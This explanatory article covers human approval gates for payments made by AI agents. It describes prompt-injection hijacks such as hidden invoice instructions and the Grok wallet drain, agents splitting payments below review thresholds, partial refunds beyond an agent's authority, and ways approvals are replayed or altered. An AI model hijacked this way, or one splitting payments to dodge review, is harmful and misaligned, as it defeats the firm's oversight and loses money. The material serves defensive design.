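# Human co-signature gates on AI agent payments and how they fail

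## What a human co-signature gate is

A human co-signature gate blocks a risky payment by an AI agent until the required people have approved it, usually with a cryptographic signature. An AI agent here is a program built on a large language model that plans its own steps and carries them out through other software, including payment software. A rule selects the risky payments by size or recipient, and most payments go through without human approval.

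Banks have long used a similar rule called maker-checker, in which one person (the maker) enters a transaction and a different person (the checker) releases it. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024), a guide for Citi's business customers, lists payment scams, stolen passwords, typing errors and fraud by staff as the problems a checker is there to catch. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a stricter definition of *dual authorization*, which requires at least two authorized people to take part, each capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorized procedure. When an AI agent makes a payment, the agent takes the maker's place and every person at the gate is a checker.

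### How agents come to spend money

An agent cannot pay anyone until someone connects it to a source of funds. *Giving agents the ability to pay* (Hill) describes a consumer wallet from the payments company Stripe. The agent submits a spend request, and if the owner approves it, the agent receives a single-use card number or equivalent token without seeing the owner's real card details. Software can also pay other software directly. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes how this works in the x402 protocol. A web server answers a request with the code "402 Payment Required" and payment instructions, and the agent pays and repeats the request with no person involved. Other schemes rely on a mandate, which is a signed, machine-readable statement of what the agent may buy.

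Companies are starting to use agents for accounts payable, the work of paying suppliers. In April 2026, Microsoft began rolling out a release of its Business Central accounting software with expanded agent features, according to ITWeb's *Keeping the human in the finance loop* (2026), a piece issued by the consultancy Braintree. Braintree's Claire van der Merwe says the agents can run accounts payable from end to end, and that finance leaders have to decide how much of it the agents should do.

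Most agent payments are tiny. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, cites a count by the firm Keyrock of just over $73 million across 176 million blockchain transactions between May 2025 and April 2026, an average of about 41 cents. People could not review that many payments, and there would be little point in reviewing such small ones. The reason to require human approval is the occasional large payment, especially when it can't be reversed. The wallet provider Fireblocks warns customers in *x402 agent spending controls* that blockchain transfers authorized by an agent are irreversible.

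A gate also helps keep payment duties separate. A firm normally gives different people the jobs of adding a supplier, approving an invoice and releasing the money. An agent with access to all of these systems can collapse those controls into a single identity, according to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026). A gate returns at least the last step to a person. As CyberScoop reported, NCSC-NZ's *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance that New Zealand's cyber-security agency wrote with five others from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, calls for a person to sign off high-impact actions. It leaves the choice of those actions to the system's designers, not the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends human stop-points for purchases above a set value, but notes that they slow a system down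 and make it harder to scale.

### Two of five

For example, a firm might let an agent make supplier payments below $10,000 on its own but require two of five named employees to approve any payment of $10,000 or more. This is the second-lowest level on the four-level scale that Mao and colleagues use for agent autonomy, where the agent carries out routine transactions within strict limits and people approve the exceptions.

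"Two of five" is a quorum, the number k of approvals required from a group of n permitted signers. Any two of the five employees can approve a payment, so the firm can still pay its suppliers when three are away. A thief would have to take over two employees' phones to release a payment. Kayhan advises naming at least three approvers for each transaction, to cover holidays and illness, but each added approver gives an attacker another person to target. If one employee declines a payment, two of the other four can still approve it unless the firm's rule treats a refusal as a veto.

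The employees approve each payment with a digital signature. Each employee has a private key, a secret number held on a phone or small hardware device, and the firm keeps the matching public key on file. The device combines the private key with the payment details to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check. If someone alters the amount afterwards, the check fails. According to NIST's definition of *digital signature*, a properly implemented signature provides origin authentication (it shows which key made it), data integrity (the data have not changed since) and non-repudiation (the signer cannot credibly deny it later). The signature does not show whether the key's owner was holding the phone, read the screen or understood the payment, and a gate can fail at any of these points.

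### One payment through the gate

Suppose a packaging supplier sends an invoice for $42,000. The agent reads it, matches it to an order and proposes a payment. A rule outside the agent stops the payment because it exceeds a $10,000 threshold. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends using ordinary fixed logic for this rule. If a language model checked the invoice instead, hidden instructions in it could mislead both the agent and the model, and the model could mark the payment as low-risk.

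The gate next turns the proposal into a request. It records the payer, payee, account, amount and expiry time in a fixed form and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any of those details change. In *ChainIT Transaction Truth*, Tacl, Koepp and colleagues (2026) attach every later approval to this digest. Their white paper comes from ChainIT, a company that sells payment controls, and presents parts of the system only as proposals, but it describes the order of steps in unusual detail.

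The request then goes to the five employees, and each sees the payment on a screen with the information needed to judge it. AWS warns that review is a formality if the reviewer sees only the proposed action, and recommends adding the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. The reasoning deserves the least weight, since an agent influenced by an attacker will produce reasoning that favours the attacker. The invoice, the order and the bank details already on file for the supplier are better evidence, provided the agent cannot alter them before the signer sees them.

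Two employees sign, and their signatures have to cover the same thing. In an example from *Provable Compliance* (2026), another ChainIT paper, a file of bank transfers needs two approvers, and the system does not issue permission to pay until both approvals refer to the same digest. Otherwise one person might approve $42,000 and the other an edited version. If nobody answers in time, AWS suggests passing the request to other reviewers or management, with blocking the payment as the usual safe fallback.

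Verification comes after approval and immediately before the money moves. The component executing the payment recomputes the digest from the instruction it is about to carry out and compares it with the digest the employees signed. In the two-of-five case, it must also check both signatures against the public keys on file and confirm that they belong to two different people on the list. Tacl and colleagues add a short-lived, single-use permission so that nobody can use one approval to pay the same invoice twice.

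Then the bank or wallet executes the payment and the system writes a record. AWS recommends that the record include the reviewer's identity, the payment, the decision, any escalation, and the times of the request and the response. The times are useful even when nothing has gone wrong, because an employee who approves every payment two seconds after the request is probably not reading the requests.

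### Authority to approve and control of the keys

A firm's own rules determine who has the authority to approve a payment at the gate, but which keys can move the money depends on the technical setup of the account or wallet. People often confuse the two.

In the clearest case, described by Tacl and colleagues, a company requires two officers to approve a transfer. Its wallet uses multi-party computation, which splits a private key into shares held on separate systems and needs a minimum number of them to produce a signature. The officers may hold no shares, and the systems that do hold them have no authority to decide that a supplier should be paid. A valid payment therefore needs both enough approvals and enough key shares. Two approvals cannot move money if the key shares are unavailable. The more dangerous failure is that enough key shares can move money without any approval, unless the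 systems holding them verify the approvals before signing.

A blockchain network checks that a signature is valid and that the funds are there, but not who or what signed. Tacl and colleagues point out that the signer could be the rightful owner, a former employee, someone at the company that runs the infrastructure, or an agent acting outside its purpose.

A threshold rule can create the same confusion. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey, gives a sample configuration for a cautious agent wallet that caps each transaction at $10,000 and requires two of three signers: a hardware wallet, one share of a split key and a "human backup". The first two are enough to satisfy the rule, so a payment might involve two people, one or none, depending on who controls them. A two-of-three rule is a sensible defence against the theft of a single key, but it is a human gate only if separate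 people hold the keys and have to act.

An approval is also narrower than a permission. In the worked example of *Provable Authority* (2026), the third ChainIT paper, an agent pays a routine $3,800 invoice on its own and then proposes paying a new supplier $50,000. A named manager must approve that payment and, because it exceeds $25,000, a second approver must too. Their approval releases only this payment and does not change the agent's own limits.

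### Four sources of a bad payment

The simplest source of a bad payment is a mistake by the agent. Mao and colleagues note that an agent can reason correctly about a transaction and still produce the wrong instruction because of an encoding or unit-conversion error. The agent in the example might request a payment of $96,000 for a $9,600 invoice. No one is trying to deceive the signers, and they can catch the error by comparing the request with the invoice beside it.

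The second source is an agent that an outsider has hijacked through prompt injection, by placing instructions in material the agent reads. A supplier's invoice might contain an instruction in white type to send the money to a different account. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* treats agent hijacking as a form of indirect prompt injection, meaning that the attacker never talks to the agent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data, only text from which it predicts the next piece, so the weakness may never be completely fixed. He advises designers to limit what the system can do, using safeguards that do not depend on a language model. A gate is such a safeguard as long as its trigger and verification run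 on fixed rules.

Such attacks have already moved money. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes how an attacker used a Morse code message on X to get two agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer 3 billion tokens worth between $150,000 and $200,000. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the founder of Bankr, the service behind the wallet, said that Grok's X account alone controlled the wallet and that about 80% of the funds later came back. A rule that held large transfers for human approval would at least have sent this one to a person for review.

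The third source is an outside fraudster, who doesn't need to tamper with the agent. A forged letter announcing a supplier's new bank account contains no hidden instructions, and it might fool an honest clerk too. The agent does its job correctly using false information, and the signers see a request that matches all the paperwork. The fraudster may also target the signers, by stealing their means of approval or by persuading them to approve. Kayhan argues for a checker because a trick that fools one person still has to fool a second.

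The last threat is a dishonest insider, who could be an employee who adds a fictitious supplier, an administrator who edits the threshold, or one of the five signers. A signer who wants to send a false payment can give one of the two required approvals and needs only one more. Banks have lost large sums this way under maker-checker rules.

### How firms deploy gates in 2026

Companies that hold cryptocurrency can buy most of these parts ready-made. In the setup Fireblocks documents, the agent never holds a private key and has to ask Fireblocks to sign each payment. The spending limits are in Fireblocks's policy rules, not in the agent's code. These rules can cap each payment, restrict who may receive money, and require a human approver above a chosen amount. The approval request goes to a mobile app, and the rules hold even if an attacker takes over the machine running the agent. Fireblocks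 also tells customers to require two approvers for any change to the rules, because anyone who can edit the threshold can switch off the gate. It advises them to keep little money in the agent's account to limit the loss if everything else fails.

Firms that build their own gate can follow the AWS guidance, which sorts an agent's actions into tiers. The agent can read data freely, but it needs one reviewer for low-risk changes and stricter approval for financial transactions. Stricter approval can mean several reviewers or a separate channel, but AWS also allows a single reviewer, so a firm can follow the guidance and still have no second signature on its largest payments.

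Consumer services ask one person for approval. When Stripe launched its agent wallet, the owner had to review every request on the web or in a phone app, and Hill announced plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may act without asking. Stripe has since connected the wallet to Muse, Meta's personal agent, which can check out instantly at more than a million businesses. Users approve the total of every purchase in the chat where they talk to the agent. Citi's business customers, by contrast, can have the checker verify and release a payment on an independent device.

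## Review thresholds and payments split to stay below them

The rule that stopped the $42,000 packaging invoice was based only on the amount, the most common trigger for review. In an example from Rijo's *Approval threshold* (2026), an advertising agent's $25,000 purchase of television ads pauses because the agent's limit is $20,000. Some policies set two amounts. In a sample from the *Agent Governance Protocol*, documentation from the banking standards body BIAN, a purchasing agent needs human approval above £500 and has a maximum of £2,000.

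An amount threshold won't catch a $6,000 payment to a thief if the threshold is higher than that, so gates usually add other triggers, such as a new payee. Changed bank details should count as a new payee, because a forged letter about a supplier's new account changes only those details. A payee should count as new until a person has approved it. If a completed payment were enough to establish a payee, an attacker could have the agent send $50 to an account and then $9,500 the next day.

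A firm might also set thresholds by payment method, reviewing card payments of $10,000 or more and blockchain payments of $1,000 or more, because a cardholder can dispute a purchase but nobody can recall a blockchain transfer. A gate can also compare a payment with the supplier's history and hold, for example, any invoice more than three times the median of the last twelve. Ordinary code can apply that rule, but the rule will hold some honest invoices, and a patient fraudster can raise the median a little each month.

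An agent can pass all of these checks and still buy something it should not have bought. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a corporate card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. BIAN's sample policy partly addresses this by restricting the agent to office supplies.

Any one trigger should be enough to send a payment to review. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agent payments under human control, instead approves a payment if any one of the agent's policies allows it. If a firm adds an emergency policy with a higher limit than its everyday policy, the higher limit therefore applies all the time unless the firm restricts when the emergency policy applies. *AESP* requires human authorization for any change that broadens an agent's permissions.

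### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose the firm's agent makes 1,000 payments a month. Of these, 900 are below $1,000, another 80 are below $10,000, and 20 are $10,000 or more. Each reviewed payment needs two signers, and each signer spends five minutes on it.

| Review payments from | Payments reviewed a month | Signers' time a month | Largest payment nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes | just under $10,000 |
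| $1,000 | 100 | 16 hours 40 minutes | just under $1,000 |
| $0 | 1,000 | about 167 hours | none |

Reviewing every payment would take roughly one employee's full working month. Reviewers would probably not keep spending five minutes on each payment, because people look less closely as requests accumulate (approval fatigue). A $10,000 threshold makes the work easy, but 980 payments a month go out without human review.

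A firm might reasonably set a higher threshold for a more reliable agent, though even an agent that tests well can still be deceived by forged paperwork. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) recommends basing spending authority on each model's measured performance. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 of its tasks designed to cheat the agent, while GPT-6 Luna passed two. A firm that switches to a cheaper model should therefore reconsider its threshold at the same time.

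### Ten payments of $9,500

A threshold limits the size of each unreviewed payment but not the total, so a large payment can avoid review if it is split into parts that each stay below the threshold. An attacker who controls the agent can replace one payment of $95,000, which two people would have to approve, with ten of $9,500 that go through without review.

Researchers already treat payment splitting as a standard attack. *FinVault* (2026), a set of safety tests for financial agents, includes a scenario in which the agent uses a transaction-splitting tool to keep a large remittance below reporting thresholds. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (2026) explains that rules about single transactions don't account for history or cumulative spending, so a series of valid payments can exceed what the owner intended.

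The usual remedy for splitting is a cumulative limit, a cap on the total paid over a period. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $100 on each purchase of office supplies and $250 a day. Three $90 purchases in one day would each stay within the first limit but together exceed the second. The paper distinguishes splitting from threshold laundering, in which the gate checks an order's total before it is final. An order might pass at $9,000 and then grow to $11,000 with delivery charges. Repeating the existing check on the final amount fixes this, but catching split payments requires a new rule about their sum.

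Suppose the firm adds a limit of $20,000 in any seven days. The first two payments of $9,500 total $19,000 and go through. The third would bring the total to $28,500, so the gate sends it to the signers. If the total instead reset every Monday, the attacker could send two payments on Sunday and two more the next morning, for $38,000 in two days.

A patient attacker can still send two payments every seven days. That moves $19,000 a week, so the full $95,000 is gone four weeks after the first pair. If nobody notices, an attacker who keeps up this pace takes $988,000 in a year. A second limit over a longer period helps. A cap of $50,000 in any 30 days would send the sixth payment to review, two weeks after the first.

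An attacker with more agents does not need to wait. If five agents each have their own $20,000 limit, each can send two payments of $9,500, and the whole $95,000 leaves in one week, or even one minute. The attacker may not have to hijack five agents, since an employee with permission to create agents can create four more. Spreading the money over ten suppliers defeats a per-supplier limit in the same way.

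The firm therefore has to add up payments across payees, across agents and across the people who control them. To do this, it must know when two names belong to the same person, which is difficult when someone can obtain many identities (a Sybil attack).

### Cash deposits and purchase cards

US law requires banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Some customers avoid the report in the same way, by splitting their deposits, a practice called structuring.

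Regulators counter splitting partly by making banks add cash transactions together. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in or out in one business day. Weekend deposits count towards the next business day. The current text, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires the bank to include all its domestic branches, so a customer can't stay below the threshold by using several of them. Five agents with one owner are much like those branches, so the firm should combine their totals too.

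The rules also forbid splitting transactions if the purpose is to evade the reporting requirements, under eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions*. The legal definition, which Wolters Kluwer's *"Structuring" and your obligations with respect to structuring* quotes, covers breaking a sum above $10,000 into smaller ones even if the total never passes $10,000 at any one institution on any one day. Someone who deposits $9,500 on each of ten days stays below the daily threshold but commits an offence if the purpose was to avoid a report.

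A firm can copy the summing rule directly. The ban is less useful against agents because it relies on the threat of punishment, which might deter an employee who directs an agent to split a payment but will not deter an anonymous attacker who has hijacked an agent.

Holders of government purchase cards often split purchases for reasons other than theft. A cardholder may divide an order for office furniture in two to avoid a slower buying procedure. Auditors look for several payments to the same seller within a few days that together exceed the cardholder's limit. They then ask whether the buyer knew the full requirement from the start, because the second need may have arisen after the first order.

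### When an agent divides a task

Agents routinely divide tasks into parts that need separate payments. An agent that organises a trade-fair stand might pay $8,000 to the venue, $9,000 to a builder and $7,000 to a hotel. These payments total $24,000, but none has been split, because the firm owes three separate debts to three companies. Ten transfers against one $95,000 invoice are a single payment that has been split. The best way to tell these cases apart is to check which debt each payment settles, and a gate can do this if every request must include an invoice or order number. The US Code of Federal Regulations takes a similar approach to cash received by businesses, which must combine instalments that relate to a single transaction or to related transactions.

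Other signs of deliberate splitting are amounts just below the threshold and payments that resume as soon as the seven days are over. The strongest sign is that the signers had already refused a request for the full amount. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence here, as it is in an approval request.

An agent may also send a smaller payment when no attacker is involved. In a test in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an operator asked for an immediate $1,200 refund from a support role limited to $500 per call. The correct response was to pay nothing and refer the request to someone with more authority. Nine transactions failed the test because the agent made a partial refund within the $500 cap. A limit on each call blocks the large payment but doesn't make the agent ask a person about it. According to the paper, preventing partial refunds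 like these would take a further rule, such as requiring a manager's authorization before any refund.

Repeated charges can add up in the same way. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine requests, while Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Repeat charges and prices above the list price made up 112 of the benchmark's 141 scam events. The benchmark's remedy is to check each charge against earlier receipts and the listed price, which would catch a duplicate long before the charges reached a cumulative limit.

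The gate should therefore count payments regardless of intent. Intent matters afterwards, when the firm decides whether to raise a limit or shut down an agent.

### How to add the payments up

The firm needs one shared record of payments that no agent can alter. For each new payment, the gate follows these steps:

1. Convert the amount into a single currency. List the groups the payment belongs to: the payee, the invoice, the agent, the person who controls the agent, and the whole firm. Treat payees with the same owner as one.
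2. Lock the totals for those groups so that no other request can read or change them.
3. For each group and each period, such as seven days and 30 days, calculate *S* + *R* + *a*. Here *S* is the total of completed payments that nobody reviewed, *R* is the amount reserved for payments in progress, and *a* is the new amount.
4. If any result exceeds the limit for its group and period, or if another trigger applies, unlock the totals and send the payment to the signers.
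5. Otherwise, reserve *a* in every group, unlock the totals and let the payment proceed.
6. When the payment completes, move *a* from *R* to *S* and record the date. Cancel the reservation only when the payment can no longer go through.

Reservations are necessary because agents can work in parallel. If ten requests for $9,500 arrive at the same time and the gate counts only completed payments, the total is zero for each request and all ten pass. With the lock and reservations, the gate counts the $19,000 already reserved when it checks the third request.

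Cancelling a reservation too early reopens the gap, because the agent could still send a signed blockchain transaction to the network hours later, even if the first attempt seemed to fail. *AESP* includes outstanding reservations in its daily, weekly and monthly totals. It turns a reservation into a debit as soon as the signing component returns a signature, and releases the reservation only if signing fails. However, *AESP* keeps separate totals for each agent and each currency or token, so a firm would have to combine them to stop the five-agent attack.

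*S* excludes payments that people have approved. Otherwise the approved $42,000 packaging invoice would use up the supplier's limit, and every small bill from that supplier would need review for a week. Signers need to see the other payments that make up the total, because the third transfer in the example is an unremarkable $9,500 on its own, and a signer could easily approve it without learning about the first two.

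### False alarms

An honest supplier can exceed a cumulative limit. If a freight company sends invoices for $2,500 each, the ninth in a week brings the total to $22,500 and goes to the signers. The signers could instead approve a budget of $60,000 for that company for the quarter and let the invoices draw on it without separate approval. An attacker could still use up the budget, but only by paying the freight company's approved account.

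The firm-wide limit is harder to set. If the 900 smallest payments in the earlier example average $200 and the next 80 average $4,000, the firm makes $500,000 of unreviewed payments a month, or about $115,000 a week. A firm-wide limit of $20,000 would run out on the first working day. The firm needs a much higher firm-wide limit, perhaps $150,000, but can keep the $20,000 limit for each payee. An attacker could then try to split $95,000 among ten payees, but the new-payee rule would require a person to have approved each of them.

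Bank regulators have also had to decide which payments to count together. Wolters Kluwer's *General rule and definitions* describes a 1992 letter from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the US deposit insurer, about employees who cash their pay cheques on the same day. The cheques are all drawn on one employer's account and total more than $10,000, but the bank need not add them up because each employee is acting separately. The same question arises when an agent reimburses 30 employees for travel. A limit for each payee will let those payments through, while a limit on the funding account might stop them.

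An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose. A hijacked agent could use up the limits by paying genuine bills early, so that dozens of routine payments go to the signers with the fraudulent one among them. Early payment is hard to recognise as an attack, so the gate should also alert someone when the number of requests jumps.

### Who stops the reuse of a mandate

Many agent payments will pass through services that the firm doesn't run, and those services also need a way to keep count. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for mandates. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops authentication standards, announced that its new specifications would draw on AP2, which Google contributed, and on Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* contains version 0.2 of the specification.

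When the user is absent, AP2 relies on an open mandate, in which the user has signed a set of limits without approving a particular purchase. The agent later signs a closed mandate for each purchase. If the agent can close the same open mandate ten times, it can easily split a payment.

Earlier AP2 text did not require anyone to ensure that a mandate worked only once, and left this to whoever deployed the protocol. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) warned that ordinary retries and parallel tasks could therefore reuse a mandate even without an attacker. In the paper's simulation, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the attacks, while one that also recorded each mandate's one-time number and checked the purchase's context stopped all of them. The first verifier was bound to fail because it had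 no check for reuse, so the more useful result is that the second took only about 3.8 milliseconds per check at 10,000 transactions a second. A one-time number stops only the repeated use of one mandate, so an attacker with ten separate mandates could still make ten payments.

AP2 version 0.2 gives the shopping agent the main duty to avoid overlapping mandates. Under *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent must not present another open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* forbids the agent to sign overlapping closed mandates, but says only that credential providers (the services that supply the card or account), networks and payment processors "MAY" reject them. The same page tells designers to treat every agent as a potential attacker, even though the agent has the strictest duty.

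AP2's *Implementation Considerations* offers a partial solution in which fixed code checks each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. The agent's developer can hand that job to another company. This works well if an attacker who takes over the agent cannot reach the code or the key. A merchant or bank cannot tell from a valid signature whether the developer has set it up this way.

The credential provider, and the card network if there is one, must check each payment against every limit in the open mandate. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines two limits that require these verifiers to keep records of past payments. For a budget, the verifier must add the new amount to the total of earlier closed mandates and refuse the payment if the sum is above the maximum. For a recurring payment, it must track when the agent last presented the mandate and how many times it has done so. A limit on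 the size of each payment requires no such record. The specification's sample mandate allows payments of up to $200 at one merchant and sets no budget, so its protection against reuse depends mainly on the agent. A firm that uses AP2 should therefore set a budget in every mandate that allows repeated payments.

Some services cannot yet enforce AP2's budget and recurrence limits. Farigate, which sells a gate for agent actions, says in its documentation that its product records these limits but that enforcement is still on its roadmap. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a verifier that cannot confirm that a payment meets a limit can respond safely by returning an error. AP2's *Flow Examples* shows how a merchant or credential provider can use that error to bring the user back to approve the purchase directly.

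Even a properly enforced budget covers only one open mandate. Five mandates with budgets of $20,000 each allow $100,000 in total, and AP2 defines no limit across them. Replacing a mandate can also let an agent spend more than intended. The payment provider Dakota found that when customers cancelled a mandate and created a new one to change a limit, the agent silently received a fresh budget. Dakota now lets customers amend the existing mandate and carries the spending over. An agent that has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 monthly limit has 11,000 left if the limit is raised to 20,000.

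A running total can also fail because each company sees only part of the spending. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a $300 monthly grocery budget that a fourth purchase could exceed, even though the card is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. In September, EMVCo (2026), which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, proposed a shared record that merchants, banks and networks could consult to check cumulative budgets. The proposal is a draft that nobody has to adopt, so a firm whose agents pay through several providers still has to add up the payments itself before its own gate releases them.

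## How a signature is tied to one payment

When the review rule stops a payment, the approval that releases it should be valid only for that payment. This property is called binding, and an "approve" button alone does not provide it. If the gate records only that an employee clicked, software can change the payment between the click and the transfer without changing the record. A signature prevents this, but only for the payment details it covers.

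Suppose the agent proposes paying a parts supplier $12,000 for invoice 7731. The amount is above the firm's $10,000 threshold, so two of the five permitted signers must approve the payment.

### From proposal to payment

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, describe a gateway they built to hold an agent's action until a person approves it on a phone. Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, specifies an approval record that people outside the firm can check. Schrock's document is an Internet-Draft, a work in progress with no standing as a standard, and comes from a company that develops the format. Combining the two designs gives these steps:

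1. The gate writes the payment as a record in a fixed form. Two programs might write the same payment with the fields in a different order, and they would then compute different hashes. Both designs use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a standard that sorts the fields and removes optional spaces. It does not turn the text "12000" into "12000.00", so the firm must also settle how to write amounts.
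2. The gate computes a hash (the digest, or fingerprint, of the record) with SHA-256, a function that turns data of any length into 256 bits. Nobody has published a practical way to find two records with the same hash.
3. The gate prepares a request for each signer, containing the payment's hash, the signer's identifier, an expiry time and a random one-time number. In Schrock's example the request expires after 15 minutes. A second random number, the same in every request, identifies this attempt to get the payment approved.
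4. Each signer's device signs a hash of the request with a passkey, a private key that the device uses only after a fingerprint, face or PIN check. At an ordinary login, the passkey signs a random challenge from a website. Here the hash of the request takes the challenge's place.
5. The component that will pay recomputes the hashes and checks the signatures against the keys on file. It also checks that the requests have not expired, that two different people signed and that neither of them proposed the payment.
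6. It marks the attempt as used, in a single step that no parallel request can interrupt, and makes the payment. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway executes only the record it stored at the start. If the agent submits a changed version, the gateway returns an error and nothing runs.

In symbols, let *P* be the payment record and *C* the conversion to the fixed form. For signer *i*:

- *h* = SHA-256(*C*(*P*))
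- *q*ᵢ = SHA-256(*C*(*h*, *s*, *n*ᵢ, signer *i*, expiry, policy))
- *σ*ᵢ = Sign(*k*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ)

Here *s* is the number shared by all the requests, *n*ᵢ is the signer's own one-time number and *k*ᵢ is the signer's private key. Changing any character of *P* changes *h* and therefore every *q*ᵢ, so the old signatures no longer match. The policy entry is a hash of the firm's approval rules, so if the firm starts requiring three approvers while a payment is waiting, approvals given under the old rules no longer count.

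### Changes to the $12,000 payment

The table shows what the final check finds if something goes wrong after two people have approved the payment.

| What happens after approval | What the check finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The payee's account number changes | The payment's hash differs from the signed hash | No payment |
| The amount changes from $12,000 to $21,000 | The payment's hash differs from the signed hash | No payment |
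| The invoice changes from 7731 to 7732, with the same payee and amount | The hash differs only if the record includes the invoice number | No payment if it does; otherwise the payment goes through |
| The agent submits the same approval again | The hash and signatures are correct, but the attempt's number is already used | No payment, provided the gate remembers used numbers |
| One of the two approvals comes from an earlier, abandoned attempt | Both signatures are valid, but the shared numbers differ | No payment |

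Designers are most likely to get the invoice row wrong. A signature doesn't protect a field the record leaves out, and a supplier may well send two invoices for the same amount. If the record holds only the payee and amount, an approval for one invoice can be used to pay the other, even if its goods never arrived.

A signature can also be reused, because a copy of a valid signature is itself valid. Cryptography alone cannot detect reuse, so the gate has to keep a record of used approvals. Schrock promises single use only among systems that share one such record. If the firm's main and backup payment servers keep separate records, each could pay the $12,000 once. Each request in Schrock's format also names the system that may act on it, which stops an unrelated system from accepting the approval. This does not help if both servers use the same name.

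A check can also be inconclusive, for instance because the list of current signers is offline. Schrock's format therefore has three results: satisfied, refused and indeterminate. The gate should pay only if the result is satisfied. If the bank's reply never arrives, the gate should find out whether the bank made the payment before it tries again.

Who can bypass the approval check depends on where it runs. Schrock rates a deployment as strong if the system that moves the money verifies the approvals itself. A separate program in front of that system can stop a hijacked agent, but anyone who controls the program's code can bypass the check.

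Many toolkits for building agents do not bind an approval to the exact action by default. Kodathala and colleagues tested whether an approved action could change before it ran. Of the eight approval mechanisms where they could measure this, three prevented the change, one did so only partly, and four allowed it. In five, an approval worked a second time after someone restored the agent's saved state to an earlier point. A careful developer can close several of these gaps, but a firm shouldn't assume that a toolkit's built-in pause for approval ties the approval to the exact payment.

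Their own gateway did better. Using Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically, they proved that each signature is tied to one payment and works only once. The proof relies on three stated assumptions, including that the approval page accurately shows the payment, which the signature cannot guarantee.

### The European rule on amount and payee

European law requires a limited form of binding, called dynamic linking. The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains that the second Payment Services Directive requires payment providers to link a customer's authentication for a remote electronic payment to a specific amount and payee. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU's technical standards, requires that the payer be aware of the amount and payee and that the authentication code be specific to both. The provider may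 accept only a code that matches the original amount and payee.

If the parts supplier's payment fell under this rule, changing the amount or the payee would make the code invalid. Replacing invoice 7731 with 7732 would leave the code valid, because the rule does not cover the order. A gate that follows the rule exactly can therefore release money for the wrong invoice.

The standards do not require a particular technology. A recital in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) lists one-time passwords and digital signatures among the acceptable methods. If the bank and the customer's device share a secret, the bank can produce the code as well as check it, so the code is weak evidence in a dispute between the bank and the customer. Schrock's format does not allow shared secrets in the checks that an outsider performs. An auditor needs only the public key to check a digital signature.

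Firms often pay suppliers in batches. According to the EBA, the code for a batch must be specific to the total amount and the payees, and payment companies were concerned about how to achieve this when a file contains thousands of account numbers. A hash solves the size problem because it is the same length for two payments or ten thousand. But if a batch pays $12,000 to the parts supplier and $3,000 to a courier, swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the payees, so a code tied only to those would still match. The gate should hash every line of the batch, with each amount next to its payee.

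The Council, which represents the EU member states' governments, adopted its first-reading position on the proposed new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Merchants can sometimes collect a payment, such as a subscription, without fresh authentication. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, reads the Council's text as ruling this out for a purchase an agent makes because the customer asked for it. On this reading, a standing mandate given to the merchant itself would still qualify, but an agent that buys while its owner is away would need another way to meet the authentication rule.

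### Signing the purchase or signing the limits

AP2, the open standard for mandates, has two modes. In direct mode, the user is present and signs the final purchase. In autonomous mode, the user signs an open mandate and the agent signs the purchase.

In direct mode, the merchant first signs a description of the checkout, including the goods and the price. The agent then prepares a checkout mandate for the merchant, which authorizes this purchase, and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the money. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so they refer to the same order. The agent passes both mandates to a trusted surface, a screen that AP2 requires to run on fixed code with no language model, and the user approves them there.

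The merchant compares the hash in the checkout mandate with the checkout it created. If the agent swaps the order for another one at the same price, the comparison fails. AP2 therefore ties the signature to the order as well as the amount and payee, which goes further than the European rule. An outsider could hash likely orders until one matched, so the specification calls for merchants to use a signature scheme that includes randomness. After the purchase, the merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts that refer to the mandates by hash. In a dispute, the parties can check whether the receipts, the mandates and the order belong together.

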